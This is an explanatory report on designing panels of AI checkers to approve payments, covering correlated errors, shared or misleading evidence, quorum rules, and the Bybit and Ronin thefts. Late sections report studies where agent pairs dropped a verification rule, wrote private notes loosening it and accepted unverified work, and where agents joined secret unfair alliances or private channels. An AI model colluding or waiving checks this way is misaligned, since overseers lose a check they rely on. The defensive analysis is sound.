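Li and Hai measured correlations on tasks closer to approving invoices. They gave 28 models 1,557 items to approve or reject: claims with supporting or contrary evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, short computer programs, and answers that were either true or plausible misconceptions. Li and Hai knew which items were bad and had planted some of the errors themselves. Each model judged every item once with no randomness and three times with some, for 174,384 votes in total.

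Running one model several times produced nearly the same scores most of the time. The median score correlation between two runs was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and a majority of three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001. A company that fills a 3-of-5 panel with five runs of one model therefore gets roughly one independent judgment on tasks like these.

Open models from different families were less alike, with average score correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. This is close to what Kohli found once score correlations are converted to vote correlations. For checkers that err about a third of the time, as his did, a score correlation of 0.6 gives a vote correlation of about 0.40.

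The evidence is mixed on whether using different vendors reduces shared errors. Li and Hai found no clear difference on bad items between same-family and cross-family pairs after controlling for the task and the models' capability. Kohli found only a small difference, and his three most similar pairs each combined two families. In *SynthAVE*, the vote correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Buying from several vendors may help, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the chosen models err together.

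Li and Hai then tested whether knowing the correlations leads to a better choice of N. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items, chose a threshold for each committee, and measured the loss on the other half. The committees had three to nine members, and the cost ratio κ ranged from 0.25 to 4. On their scale, refusing everything has a loss of 100.

| How they chose N | Average loss |
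|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| From κ and the error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From κ, the error rates and the correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from taking costs into account, which requires no knowledge of correlations. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). It changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but many of those changes must have made little difference. Modelling the correlations helped more in predicting how much loss a given rule would cause. Predictions explained 84% of the variation in actual loss when they assumed independence and 97% when they included the correlations.

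A company choosing N for ordinary decisions can therefore start with costs and error rates. This is riskier when false approvals are very expensive, because the rare cases where several checkers fail together then account for most of the loss. Li and Hai didn't test any κ above 4. In the running example with κ at 100, 4-of-5 is the best choice if errors are assumed to be independent, with a predicted loss of 0.13. If a fifth of each checker's false approvals come from one shared cause, the actual loss is 2.1, more than twice the loss from refusing every invoice.

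### When five approvals are weaker evidence than four

When checkers make mistakes independently, every extra approval strengthens the case for paying. Li and Hai show that this can fail when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. The shared blind spot is an example if the checkers' mistakes on genuine invoices are still independent. The table shows how strongly each vote supports the invoice being genuine.

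| Approvals out of five | Independent errors | A fifth of false approvals from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 4 | 729 to 1 | about 1,640 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | about 30 to 1 |

Five approvals are now much weaker evidence that an invoice is genuine than four approvals and one rejection. Genuine invoices get all five approvals 59% of the time, but so does every forgery in the checkers' shared blind spot. A single rejection rules out those forgeries, and four checkers rarely approve any other kind of forgery by mistake.

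This changes which rules are worth using. In this example, 3-of-5 has the lowest average loss up to a κ of about 16, and 4-of-5 does from there to about 45. Above that, the company should refuse every invoice or find a different panel. Unanimity is never the best choice, because it rejects many more genuine invoices than 4-of-5 and does nothing about the blind spot.

Such a complete reversal is probably uncommon, since the average correlations that Li and Hai measured were nearly the same on good and bad items. Kohli's panel shows a milder and more familiar problem. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, in which the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

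### When a different model helps

Adding another model can still help when the models' errors are correlated, but it helps less. The panel in *SynthAVE* was worth only 2.6 independent votes and still beat each of its members. In a proof-search experiment, a second model also appears to have prevented several false announcements.

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system of AI agents to attack an open mathematical problem about communication over an unreliable channel. When an agent claimed to have solved it, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the proof, and all three had to approve it before the system announced a solution. Twelve attempts reached this stage. Gemini approved three of them with great confidence, but GPT rejected those three, and the system announced nothing. With Gemini as the only reviewer, it would have announced a solution three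 times.

Xu and colleagues draw only cautious conclusions from their twelve attempts. No expert checked the three disputed proofs. They also didn't have Gemini review the same proofs again, so they can't tell whether a second Gemini review would have been enough or a different model was needed. Li and Hai's results suggest that using a different model was more valuable, because repeated runs of one model rarely disagreed, but it is uncertain whether this also holds for long mathematical proofs. Most of the attempts came from an agent that ran on Gemini, so Gemini may also have reviewed its own work too leniently.

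The unanimity rule contributed little to stopping the three proofs. In ten of the twelve reviews, Claude returned an error or an answer the software couldn't read, which the system recorded as a refusal to approve. Even a good proof would have failed in those cases, and the operators received no warning. A 2-of-3 rule would also have stopped the three proofs, since Gemini was the only reviewer that ever approved anything.

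Adding a less accurate model can sometimes improve a panel more than adding a more accurate one. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is optimal when errors are independent, so a weaker model can be the better choice only because it errs on different cases. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and seven from their 32 models on four datasets. In every case, swapping one or two members of the panel made of the most accurate models was enough to improve both its accuracy and the diversity of its errors. When they aimed mainly for diversity, they replaced models ranked in the top six for accuracy with models ranked 15th or lower, yet the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These gains are small, and some may reflect luck, because the search could pick whichever panel scored best on the items.

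When one agent disagrees with a mistaken majority, a system can also compare the agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model judge the evidence on each side. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, this method recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on one mathematics test and 82% on another. The agents in these tests were small models. The method also can't help when every agent makes the same mistake. Kohli found 51 such items among 1,000, but fewer than one would be expected if the agents' errors were independent.

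A company can test for shared errors before it relies on a panel. If it gives the checkers 500 forged invoices and each approves 10% of them, two independent checkers should both approve about five of the same invoices. The shared cause in the running example would raise this to about 13, and a score correlation of 0.6 would raise it to about 20. The company should test genuine invoices separately, because errors may be more correlated on one kind than the other. It should also count how often three or more checkers fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that you can't tell a shared blind spot from a few very hard cases using results from pairs, and adding checkers with the same blind spot wouldn't fix it.

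## When the agents see the same evidence or the same description of the decision

Checkers that run on different models and vote in secret can still all approve a forged invoice if they judge it from the same false information. Each checker answers a question based on a record of the payment, or a summary of that record, rather than observing the payment directly. Whoever controls the record, the summary or the question can therefore influence every vote at once.

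The falsified vendor register in the earlier example had this effect. A more capable model would also have approved the payment, because approval is the right conclusion from that record.

Now suppose the register is accurate, but the checkers read only a note from the invoice agent, which believed a fraudulent email. According to the note, the supplier changed banks in March and somebody confirmed the new account by telephone. The register can't help, because no checker opens it.

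The question can mislead checkers even when they have accurate records. If the invoice agent asks whether to pay an overdue invoice today or on Friday, both answers release the money. If it instead asks whether the amount matches the purchase order, and the amount does match, five checkers truthfully answer yes and the gate counts five approvals for a payment to the wrong account. The framing of a decision is the description, question and options that the checkers receive.

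A misleading description can do harm without fooling every checker. Suppose a reassuring description raises each checker's chance of approving a forgery from 10% to 30%, and the checkers still err independently. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the share of forgeries that the company pays rises from 0.86% to 16%, about 19 times as many.

### Three signers and one website

People have lost money by making this mistake. On 21 February 2025, thieves took approximately $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's public notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

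Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only with approvals from at least three authorised signers. They reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers deceived a Safe developer, took over his workstation and used it to get into Safe's systems. They then altered the website's code. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered code did when a Bybit signer approved a transaction:

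1. It saved a copy of the real transaction, which appeared to be a routine internal transfer.
2. It replaced the transaction with a different one and sent that to the signer's own wallet to sign.
3. After the signer approved, it put the original details back and attached the signature for the malicious transaction. The remaining signers then received the routine transfer for review.

Once they had enough signatures, the attackers submitted the malicious transaction themselves. It made Bybit's wallet run their code with its own authority, and that code replaced the program controlling the wallet. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying all the signers saw an interface with the correct address. Rivas and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the website from the attackers' code.

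None of the published accounts describes a rogue signer. The signatures were valid for the transaction that ran, so a gate that checked them against a hash of the action would have accepted it. The signers didn't know which action they were signing, and adding more signers who used the same website wouldn't have fixed that.

A second source of information helps only if the checker can understand it. The signers had one, because each had to approve the transaction in a separate wallet. Rivas and colleagues show that such a wallet could display the altered data, but mostly as long codes that people can't read. The most important difference was one field that had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction with that setting before.

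### When a record has a gap

Language models can also rely on a record even when they have better evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave four models answers that cited internet technical standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced, and the models had to detect this. The models could read the title, date and abstract of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence that announced the replacement.

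In some runs, the models also received a line from a register of replacements. When that line was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

| Model | Documents only | Documents and the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
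| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

With the register, the four models made only 19 catches in total, so at least five of the 24 errors were missed by all four. Most of the missed errors drew no objection at all. A panel of these four models, which come from three developers, would probably have approved several of those answers unanimously.

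Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't help. Describing the line as an unverified note, or warning that the register was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. But the models then raised more false alarms about older standards that were still valid. In the invoice pipeline, a warning that the vendor register may be out of date would probably stop more forgeries but also more genuine payments.

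### Summaries and leading questions

A checker that sees only the proposer's account can miss errors that are obvious from the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an AI system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A model that reviewed only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it could also read the passages, it found that one gave a price range per square foot.

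Kumar and colleagues at the AI company Hosho compared three models on a large set of such checks. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items it flagged and the share of good items it accepted. Guessing scores 0.5. The highest score without the source was 0.587, and the lowest score with it was 0.775. Providing the source therefore improved accuracy more than switching models did, even though the models' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

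A summary seems to do less damage when the checker also has the original. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this with software fixes written by AI agents. Three models judged each fix either from the code alone or from the code plus the agent's closing message about its work. On fixes that failed their tests, adding the message changed the rate of wrongful acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, which is no clear effect for any model.

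Shah and colleagues found a very different result, even though their models also had the relevant documents. The difference may have arisen because models treated the register as an authority and the closing message as an agent praising its own work. The recovery after Shah and colleagues relabelled the register as an unverified note fits this explanation, but the tasks also differed in other ways. An invoice agent that writes "I confirmed the account" may therefore be less persuasive than one that attaches a false entry from an official-looking system.

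The wording of a question can also change verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, using two differently worded instructions for the same judgment. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness, it compared each model's agreement across the two versions with its agreement when the same instruction was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task.

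Leading questions are a greater concern because they contain a false assumption. *FramingQA* (2026) built correct or incorrect assumptions into its questions and found, across nine models, that high average accuracy could coexist with almost no robustness to changes in framing. A panel could therefore do well on neutral test questions and still approve an invoice when the proposer asks, "Since the supplier has confirmed its new account, can we pay now?"

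Naming the author of a claim can also affect whether models agree about it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments from four models. The models agreed closely when they didn't know who had written a statement, but this agreement broke down when they were given a source. Agents checking an invoice probably don't need to know that it came from the chief executive's office.

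### A new model or a new source

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured separately how much a second vote helps when it comes from a different model and when it is based on different data. Their simulated agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing access rights. Some of the data behind these proposals was out of date, so an action could look safe when it wasn't.

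Two checkers reviewed each action, and both had to approve it. The first was always Qwen3-4B, a small model, and it read a copy of the data from the same source as the proposer's data. The second vote varied. The table shows how often both checkers approved an unsafe action, out of 849 unsafe proposals.

| Second vote | Data of the same origin | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
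| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The first checker alone approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals, and adding a second vote from the same model and data stopped almost none of them. Using a different model for the second vote reduced false approvals by 11.3 percentage points, while using a different data source reduced them by 40.9 points. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the language models with simple programs that erred independently, a second source still cut false approvals from 65.9% to 22.8%.

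The advantage of the second source depended on its accuracy. When only the shared data was stale, two different models reading it approved 82% of unsafe actions, compared with 7% when one of them read the independent source. When every source was degraded, the rates were 75% and 41%. When one model cast both votes in these degraded cases, the independent source reduced false approvals only from 87% to 81%.

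The benefit also disappeared in a test on documents. Zheng and colleagues asked the same checkers to review answers to questions about financial tables, some of which they had corrupted. One checker rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. A correct copy of a table doesn't help a checker that can't interpret it. This is a serious limit for invoice checks, which involve reading documents.

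Stronger models might do better than these checkers, which had only about four billion parameters and judged between 54% and 69% of individual cases correctly. The researchers also chose how often each source failed, so the ranking of the four combinations is more informative than the percentages.

The combination with the fewest false approvals is also not necessarily the best one. When the data was independent and one model cast both votes, the agent safely reached its goal without human help in 45.3% of all cases. Adding the different model reduced this to 27.5%, because that model rejected many good proposals. A company whose κ is low might prefer to change only the source.

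### A varied panel with a shared evidence file

He and Yu's cloud prototype, Semantic Quorum Assurance, uses different models and gives each checker a specialised role, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. All the checkers receive the same evidence file from the proposer, including its observations, tool outputs and summaries of its reasoning. Each also gets an extract of the system's current state from the trusted control system.

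In He and Yu's tests, a single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%. The full system approved 0.3% and rejected 3.1% of safe changes. Part of the improvement apparently came from giving the checkers specialised roles, with different questions to answer. In a preliminary test with generic instructions instead, false approvals rose to 14.8% and false rejections to 15.1%.

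But He and Yu wrote the scenarios themselves and labelled each change using the state and evidence in its file, so a careful reader of that file could, in principle, have identified every unsafe change. The 0.3% therefore measures how well the panel judged the information it received, not how well it would do if someone had falsified that information.

He and Yu also tested how the system would perform if its checkers tended to fail together. With perfect correlation, it approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. They obtained this figure by resampling votes rather than by giving the checkers a false record.

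### Counting faults instead of votes

A designer can check for shared evidence before running a panel by counting how many separate things would have to go wrong for a bad action to get N approvals. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) calls this number the structural epistemic cut.

The designer lists every root fault, such as a false register entry or a hacked supplier website, and then lists the checkers it could reach. A fault within one checker reaches only that checker. If D(x) is the set of checkers that fault x can reach, the cut is the size of the smallest group of faults that together reach at least N checkers:

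$$\text{cut} = \min\Big\{\,|C| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x \in C} D(x)\Big| \ge N \,\Big\}$$

In He and Yu's example, three reviewers on a 3-of-5 panel depend on the same stale monitoring data. One fault can affect all three, so the cut is 1 despite the five votes. The table gives the cut for several versions of the invoice panel.

| What the five checkers read | Cut under 3-of-5 | Cut under 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
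| All five read the vendor register | 1 | 1 |
| Three read the register, two read separate sources | 1 | 2 |
| Two read the register, two the supplier's website, one the purchase order | 2 | 2 |
| Each reads a separate source | 3 | 4 |

Adding checkers without raising N can't improve the cut. If the company adds two checkers to the panel in the second row but still requires three approvals, the three that read the register can still approve a forgery together. To prevent this, the company has to raise N or move one of the three to another source.

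The result also depends on how far back the designer traces each source. Two data services may look independent until someone discovers that both use the same database. For three Bybit signers on three computers, the cut would have been 3 if the list of sources had stopped at the computers, and 1 if it had included the website they shared. Finding another shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it.

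If the list is complete and every false approval traces back to a fault on it, the cut is the minimum number of faults needed for a false approval. The cut doesn't measure how likely those faults are, so a panel with a cut of 2 may still be unsafe if both faults happen every week.

The failure rates that He and Yu report come from a simulation without language models, in which they set the probabilities that faults would affect the reviewers' votes. Under a 2-of-3 rule with corrupted shared evidence, the panel approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when all members had the same model label and 96.8% when the labels differed. With separate evidence, it approved 6.7%. These figures show that the software matches the theory. He and Yu have also written a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models, but they report no results from it.

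### A rule for models and sources that fail together

The cut deals only with false approvals, but a shared fault can also block good actions. A more general method protects against both by listing the groups of checkers that might fail together and choosing an approval rule that still works if any one of those groups fails.

Suppose the company has three model families and three sources, and assigns one checker to each combination.

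| | Supplier's website | Vendor register | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Family B | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Family C | C1 | C2 | C3 |

The goal is to withstand one bad family and one bad source at the same time. If family B has a blind spot and somebody falsifies the register, five of the nine checkers fail (B1, B2, B3, A2 and C2). Every other choice of one family and one source also affects five.

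No single value of N can both block a forged invoice that the five approve and pass a genuine one that they reject. Blocking the forged invoice requires N to be at least 6, but the genuine one would get only four honest approvals, so passing it requires N to be at most 4.

Giving some checkers more weight doesn't help either. Each checker belongs to five of the nine possible groups, so a group holds five ninths of the total weight on average, and at least one group holds that much or more. The threshold has to be higher than that group's weight to stop it from approving a forgery, but then the other four checkers don't have enough weight to approve a genuine invoice.

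A rule that considers which checkers approved can do both. The gate pays unless there is one family and one source such that every approving checker belongs to that family or uses that source.

- If B and the register mislead their five checkers into approving a forgery, family B and the register account for all the approvals. The gate refuses.
- If the same five reject a genuine invoice, A1, A3, C1 and C3 approve it. Any one family and one source leave out at least one of these four. For example, family A and the supplier's website leave out C3. The gate pays.

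Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter developed the theory behind this rule in their work on Byzantine quorum systems in the 1990s. Their term for the list of groups that may fail together is a "fail-prone system". If the remaining checkers judge correctly, a safe and usable rule exists exactly when no two groups on the list together include every checker. The grid meets this condition because any two of its groups leave out at least one checker.

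The condition M ≥ 2f + 1 applies to the special case in which any group of f checkers might fail. With f = 5, it would require 11 checkers. Nine checkers are enough here because only nine of the 126 possible groups of five are on the list.

Honest errors weaken the guarantee considerably. The next table assumes that each unaffected checker errs independently 10% of the time.

| Rule for nine checkers | Forgery paid, no shared fault | Forgery paid, one family and one source misled into approving | Genuine invoice paid, one family and one source misled into rejecting |
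|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-9 | 0.83% | 100% | 66% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 100% | 0% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.006% | 34% | 0% |
| Grid rule | 0.88% | 34% | 66% |

Only the grid rule offers some protection in both directions. But once five checkers wrongly approve a forgery, one mistake among the other four is enough to get it paid. On ordinary forgeries, the grid rule does about ten times worse than 5-of-9, because three mistaken approvals are enough if they come from three different families and three different sources.

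A company with more models and sources could use a smaller panel. If each of five checkers has its own model family and source, one bad family and one bad source affect at most two checkers, so an ordinary 3-of-5 rule withstands both faults. The grid is useful when independent sources are scarce, as they usually are for invoices.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) also analyses this grid. It found that, at equal safety, counting sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best vote count blocked 7.4%.

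### Remedies and what they cost

Separate records are the most direct remedy, but the company has to make sure they really are separate. A copy of the vendor register in another program will contain the same false account number. Calling the supplier is a better check, as long as the phone number comes from the original contract and not the invoice. After the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommended verifying each transaction with another program on a separate secure workstation.

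Extra sources cost money to maintain and cause false rejections when they differ for innocent reasons. A supplier's website might show its new account a week before the company updates the register. If the checkers need both sources to match, they will stop a genuine payment that week, and somebody will have to investigate.

Another remedy is to let the checkers gather the evidence themselves from primary data. A checker could look up the supplier's account number before it sees the invoice agent's answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for checkers that can use tools, because some facts are not in the text they receive. For instance, a checker may have to run a software fix to find out whether it works.

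Checkers don't need the company's entire archive. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of a model's ability to find errors, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents reduced that ability by 2 to 5 percentage points. Someone other than the proposer should select the relevant part. The proposer shouldn't write the question either. The company can write it once for each type of action, name the facts to verify, and always include the option to refuse.

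Checkers that collect their own data take longer and use more computing power, and every document they open might contain a planted instruction. Even with a ready-made evidence file, He and Yu's panels processed about 8,100 tokens (short pieces of text) for a low-risk change with two checkers and 82,700 for a high-risk one with seven. In He and Yu's design, a trusted system fetches the data for sandboxed checkers, which reduces the danger from outside access. The company could have that system send each checker a different source, so that they work from separate records.

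Checking some conditions doesn't require a language model. An ordinary program can compare two account numbers in milliseconds, and a cleverly worded note won't change the result. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service enforcing fixed rules on transactions might have prevented the Bybit theft. But fixed rules also block legitimate exceptions, such as the unusual transaction that Bybit had approved before.

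A program's check also depends entirely on its record. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple lookup would have caught every replacement listed in the register and none of the 24 missing from it. Fixed checks therefore work best when a separate source can confirm the record.

Finally, the gate can check important conditions as it carries out the action. Otherwise, a supplier might cancel an invoice between the last vote and the transfer, and the company would pay it based on outdated evidence.

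Zheng and colleagues tested this with a working database. In 36 runs for each method, they had another program change the data after the final check but before the agent acted. Every method that relied only on model votes, including the one with an independent source, made the same 12 unsafe changes.

They also tested a guard that rechecks the conditions within the database transaction that makes the change, so no other program can alter the data between the check and the change. A guard covering only some of the conditions still allowed nine unsafe changes in those 36 runs. A guard covering all the conditions allowed none in 216 runs of various kinds and safely completed 81% of the tasks. Independent votes followed by the partial guard safely completed only 41%. These tests used one local database and one competing program, so they don't show how well the method works across several companies'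 systems.

A complete guard is possible only if the database can evaluate every condition. It can verify that an invoice is still open and unpaid, but not whether the supplier delivered the goods. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, many actions had no usable guard. A policy that used the guard where possible and then checked against independent data allowed unsafe actions in 0.8% of cases, but it referred 56% of cases to a person.

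## When several agents are compromised or collude

With one rogue on the panel, about 5% of forged invoices get paid under the 3-of-5 rule. If two rogues approve a forgery, a mistake by any one of the three honest checkers is enough to get it paid, and the rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Three rogues can get any invoice paid.

Collusion doesn't change the limits on N, because the earlier count already assumed that all the rogues vote the same way. N must be at least c + 1 to prevent c colluders from forcing a payment, and at most M − c to prevent them from vetoing one. In a panel of five, only N = 3 meets both limits against two colluders, and no N meets both against three. The table adds honest errors at the usual rates.

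| Rule | Forged invoice paid, two colluders | Forged invoice paid, three colluders | Genuine invoice paid, two colluders reject it | Genuine invoice paid, three colluders reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 27% | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.8% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 4-of-7 | 8.1% | 34% | 92% | 66% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 59% | 0% |
| 5-of-9 | 2.6% | 11% | 97% | 89% |

The 4-of-7 rule meets both limits for three colluders, but the colluders still get a third of forged invoices paid. Meeting both limits prevents this only if honest checkers almost never make mistakes.

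These figures can also understate how well a coalition hides. Its members might vote honestly on 999 invoices and collude on the thousandth, and their voting records would look normal.

How worried a company should be depends on how a second and third checker could end up acting with a rogue first one. One break-in might compromise all three, one party might be posing as all three, or the agents might cooperate.

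### One break-in that reaches several checkers

Suppose each of the five checkers has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that three or more are compromised at once is then about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose all five run under one administrator account, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking it over. The shared account makes a compromised majority about 100 times as likely. Raising N, the number of votes required, doesn't help, because the attacker controls all five votes.

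This is roughly how thieves emptied the Ronin bridge in March 2022. The bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the blockchain of the video game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. In late 2021, a separate organisation that ran a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended after a few weeks, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems, got its four keys, used the old permission to obtain a fifth signature, and took about $620 million. The company noticed six days later, when a user couldn't make a withdrawal.

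The Ronin thieves held enough validator keys to approve the theft themselves, without any collusion among validators. The validators' owners approved nothing, whereas the Bybit signers approved a transaction they misunderstood. The theft required five keys, but these belonged to only two organisations, and a forgotten permission meant that compromising one of them was enough.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five of the nine validators to eight. That would have stopped the same attack, but it also lets any two validators block every withdrawal, so a company running four of them can halt the bridge by itself.

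AI checkers that share a model or supplier are exposed in the same way. Text planted in an invoice that takes over one copy of a model will probably take over the other four, and a malicious update from a supplier changes every checker built on that supplier's product. The company may not know that its checkers share a model, since products from five vendors can all call the same one. He and Yu's count of root faults, from the previous section, can include these dependencies if the designer lists administrator accounts, key holders and model suppliers alongside the data sources.

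### One party under several names

An attacker who can add checkers to the panel doesn't need to compromise the existing ones. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur named this attack and showed that one party can practically always pass itself off as many when no central authority vouches for identities.

Signatures don't prevent an attacker from inventing extra checkers, because each invented checker has its own key and signs correctly. The attack is also unusually easy with AI agents. A fraudster who wants three human accomplices has to find and pay them, but adding three copies of an agent takes little more than registering them.

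A company that runs its own panel acts as the authority Douceur describes, since it keeps the register of checkers. The danger is greater in open markets where outsiders can offer checking agents. Suppose one fraudster controls 20 of the 100 agents in such a market, and a company draws five at random under a 3-of-5 rule. The fraudster will control at least three of the five 5.3% of the time. If the fraudster registers another 60 agents, it controls 80 of 160, and that chance rises to 50%.

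Charging a deposit for each registration makes this attack more expensive but favours whoever has the most money. Verifying the legal owner of each agent and giving each owner one vote is a stronger defence, although an owner could set up shell companies to get more votes.

### Pairs that stop checking each other

Agents can also jointly drop a check when no attacker is involved. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-episode game with two agents. In each episode, both agents solved a task, such as searching data or analysing code, and then accepted or rejected the other's solution. The rules allowed them to accept only after reading their partner's complete work log. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but each agent could send only about 1,000, so the rules always required them to reject.

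The scoring discouraged agents from following the rule. A verdict earned ten points if it matched the true quality of the work, and the work was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule was usually told that it had judged wrongly.

No agent accepted without the log in the first episode. But over ten episodes, both agents in pairs running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, accepted without it 65% of the time, and every pair did so at least once. Luo and colleagues also scored published runs of ten models on the same tasks, and the rate ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but wasn't the safest model, with a rate of 82%.

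In the published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first broke it.

"Collusion" is a slightly too strong word for this. The rule could be satisfied only by refusing everything, accepting was usually the right judgment of the work, and many pairs never discussed what they were doing. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), another study of the same game, only nine of 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement. Still, a gate that received these approvals would count them as two checks even though neither agent had checked anything.

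Cahyono tested what makes the habit stop. He had pairs of agents play a shorter version of the game until both had twice accepted work without the log, saved their history, and then resumed the game with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
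| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of ten points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents' memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for a replaced agent offer limited reassurance. The newcomer refused unverified work, but the agent that stayed kept accepting it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. While the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. Even when the newcomer came from a different model, the pair returned to mutual acceptance within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

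Removing the reason for the habit worked without wiping anything. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and made one agent's work faulty. Its partner accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases across the three models. A company whose checkers keep waiving a rule should first find out whether they can follow it and still get any work through.

Cahyono's newcomers could serve the same purpose as the substitutes who cover for bank staff during their two weeks' leave, because the newcomers always began by rejecting. But the company has to look at the disagreement at once, before the newcomer adapts, and clear the memory of the agent that stayed. The results come from one kind of task and from pairs chosen because they already had the habit, so other pairs may drop it more easily.

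### Offers of a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would collude when offered the chance. Four agents played either a bluffing game or a resource-sharing game. One of them was offered a private message channel or secret strategic advice, described in the offer as unfair to the other players. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the alliance started only if the partner also agreed.

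Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

Claude's refusals had a large effect on the other models. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it often picked Claude as its partner, so only 30% of its message channels and 3% of its secret advice alliances started. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 23% and 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually picked GPT-4.1 for secret advice, so almost all of its advice alliances started.

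That protection was partly luck, because it depended on whom the recruiter approached. Claude turned down the invitation but didn't warn anyone, so a recruiter with more than one attempt could have moved on to a willing partner.

The refusals also depended on wording. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the secret advice about half the time, while Qwen accepted them 58% and 90% of the time, respectively. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral version after refusing the one described as unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down fair tools open to every player, so its refusal of the unfair ones may be weak evidence of how it views collusion. These experiments also used games, and taking an advantage over rivals in a bluffing contest differs from helping to pay a forged invoice.

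### A private channel in a cooperative team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closer comparison for a payment panel, because its agents were also supposed to cooperate. They worked towards one team goal as they shared out software tasks, hospital resources or meeting times. The researchers gave two of the agents a channel that the others couldn't read. They measured whether the pair did better than the rest of the team, and had another model rate the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

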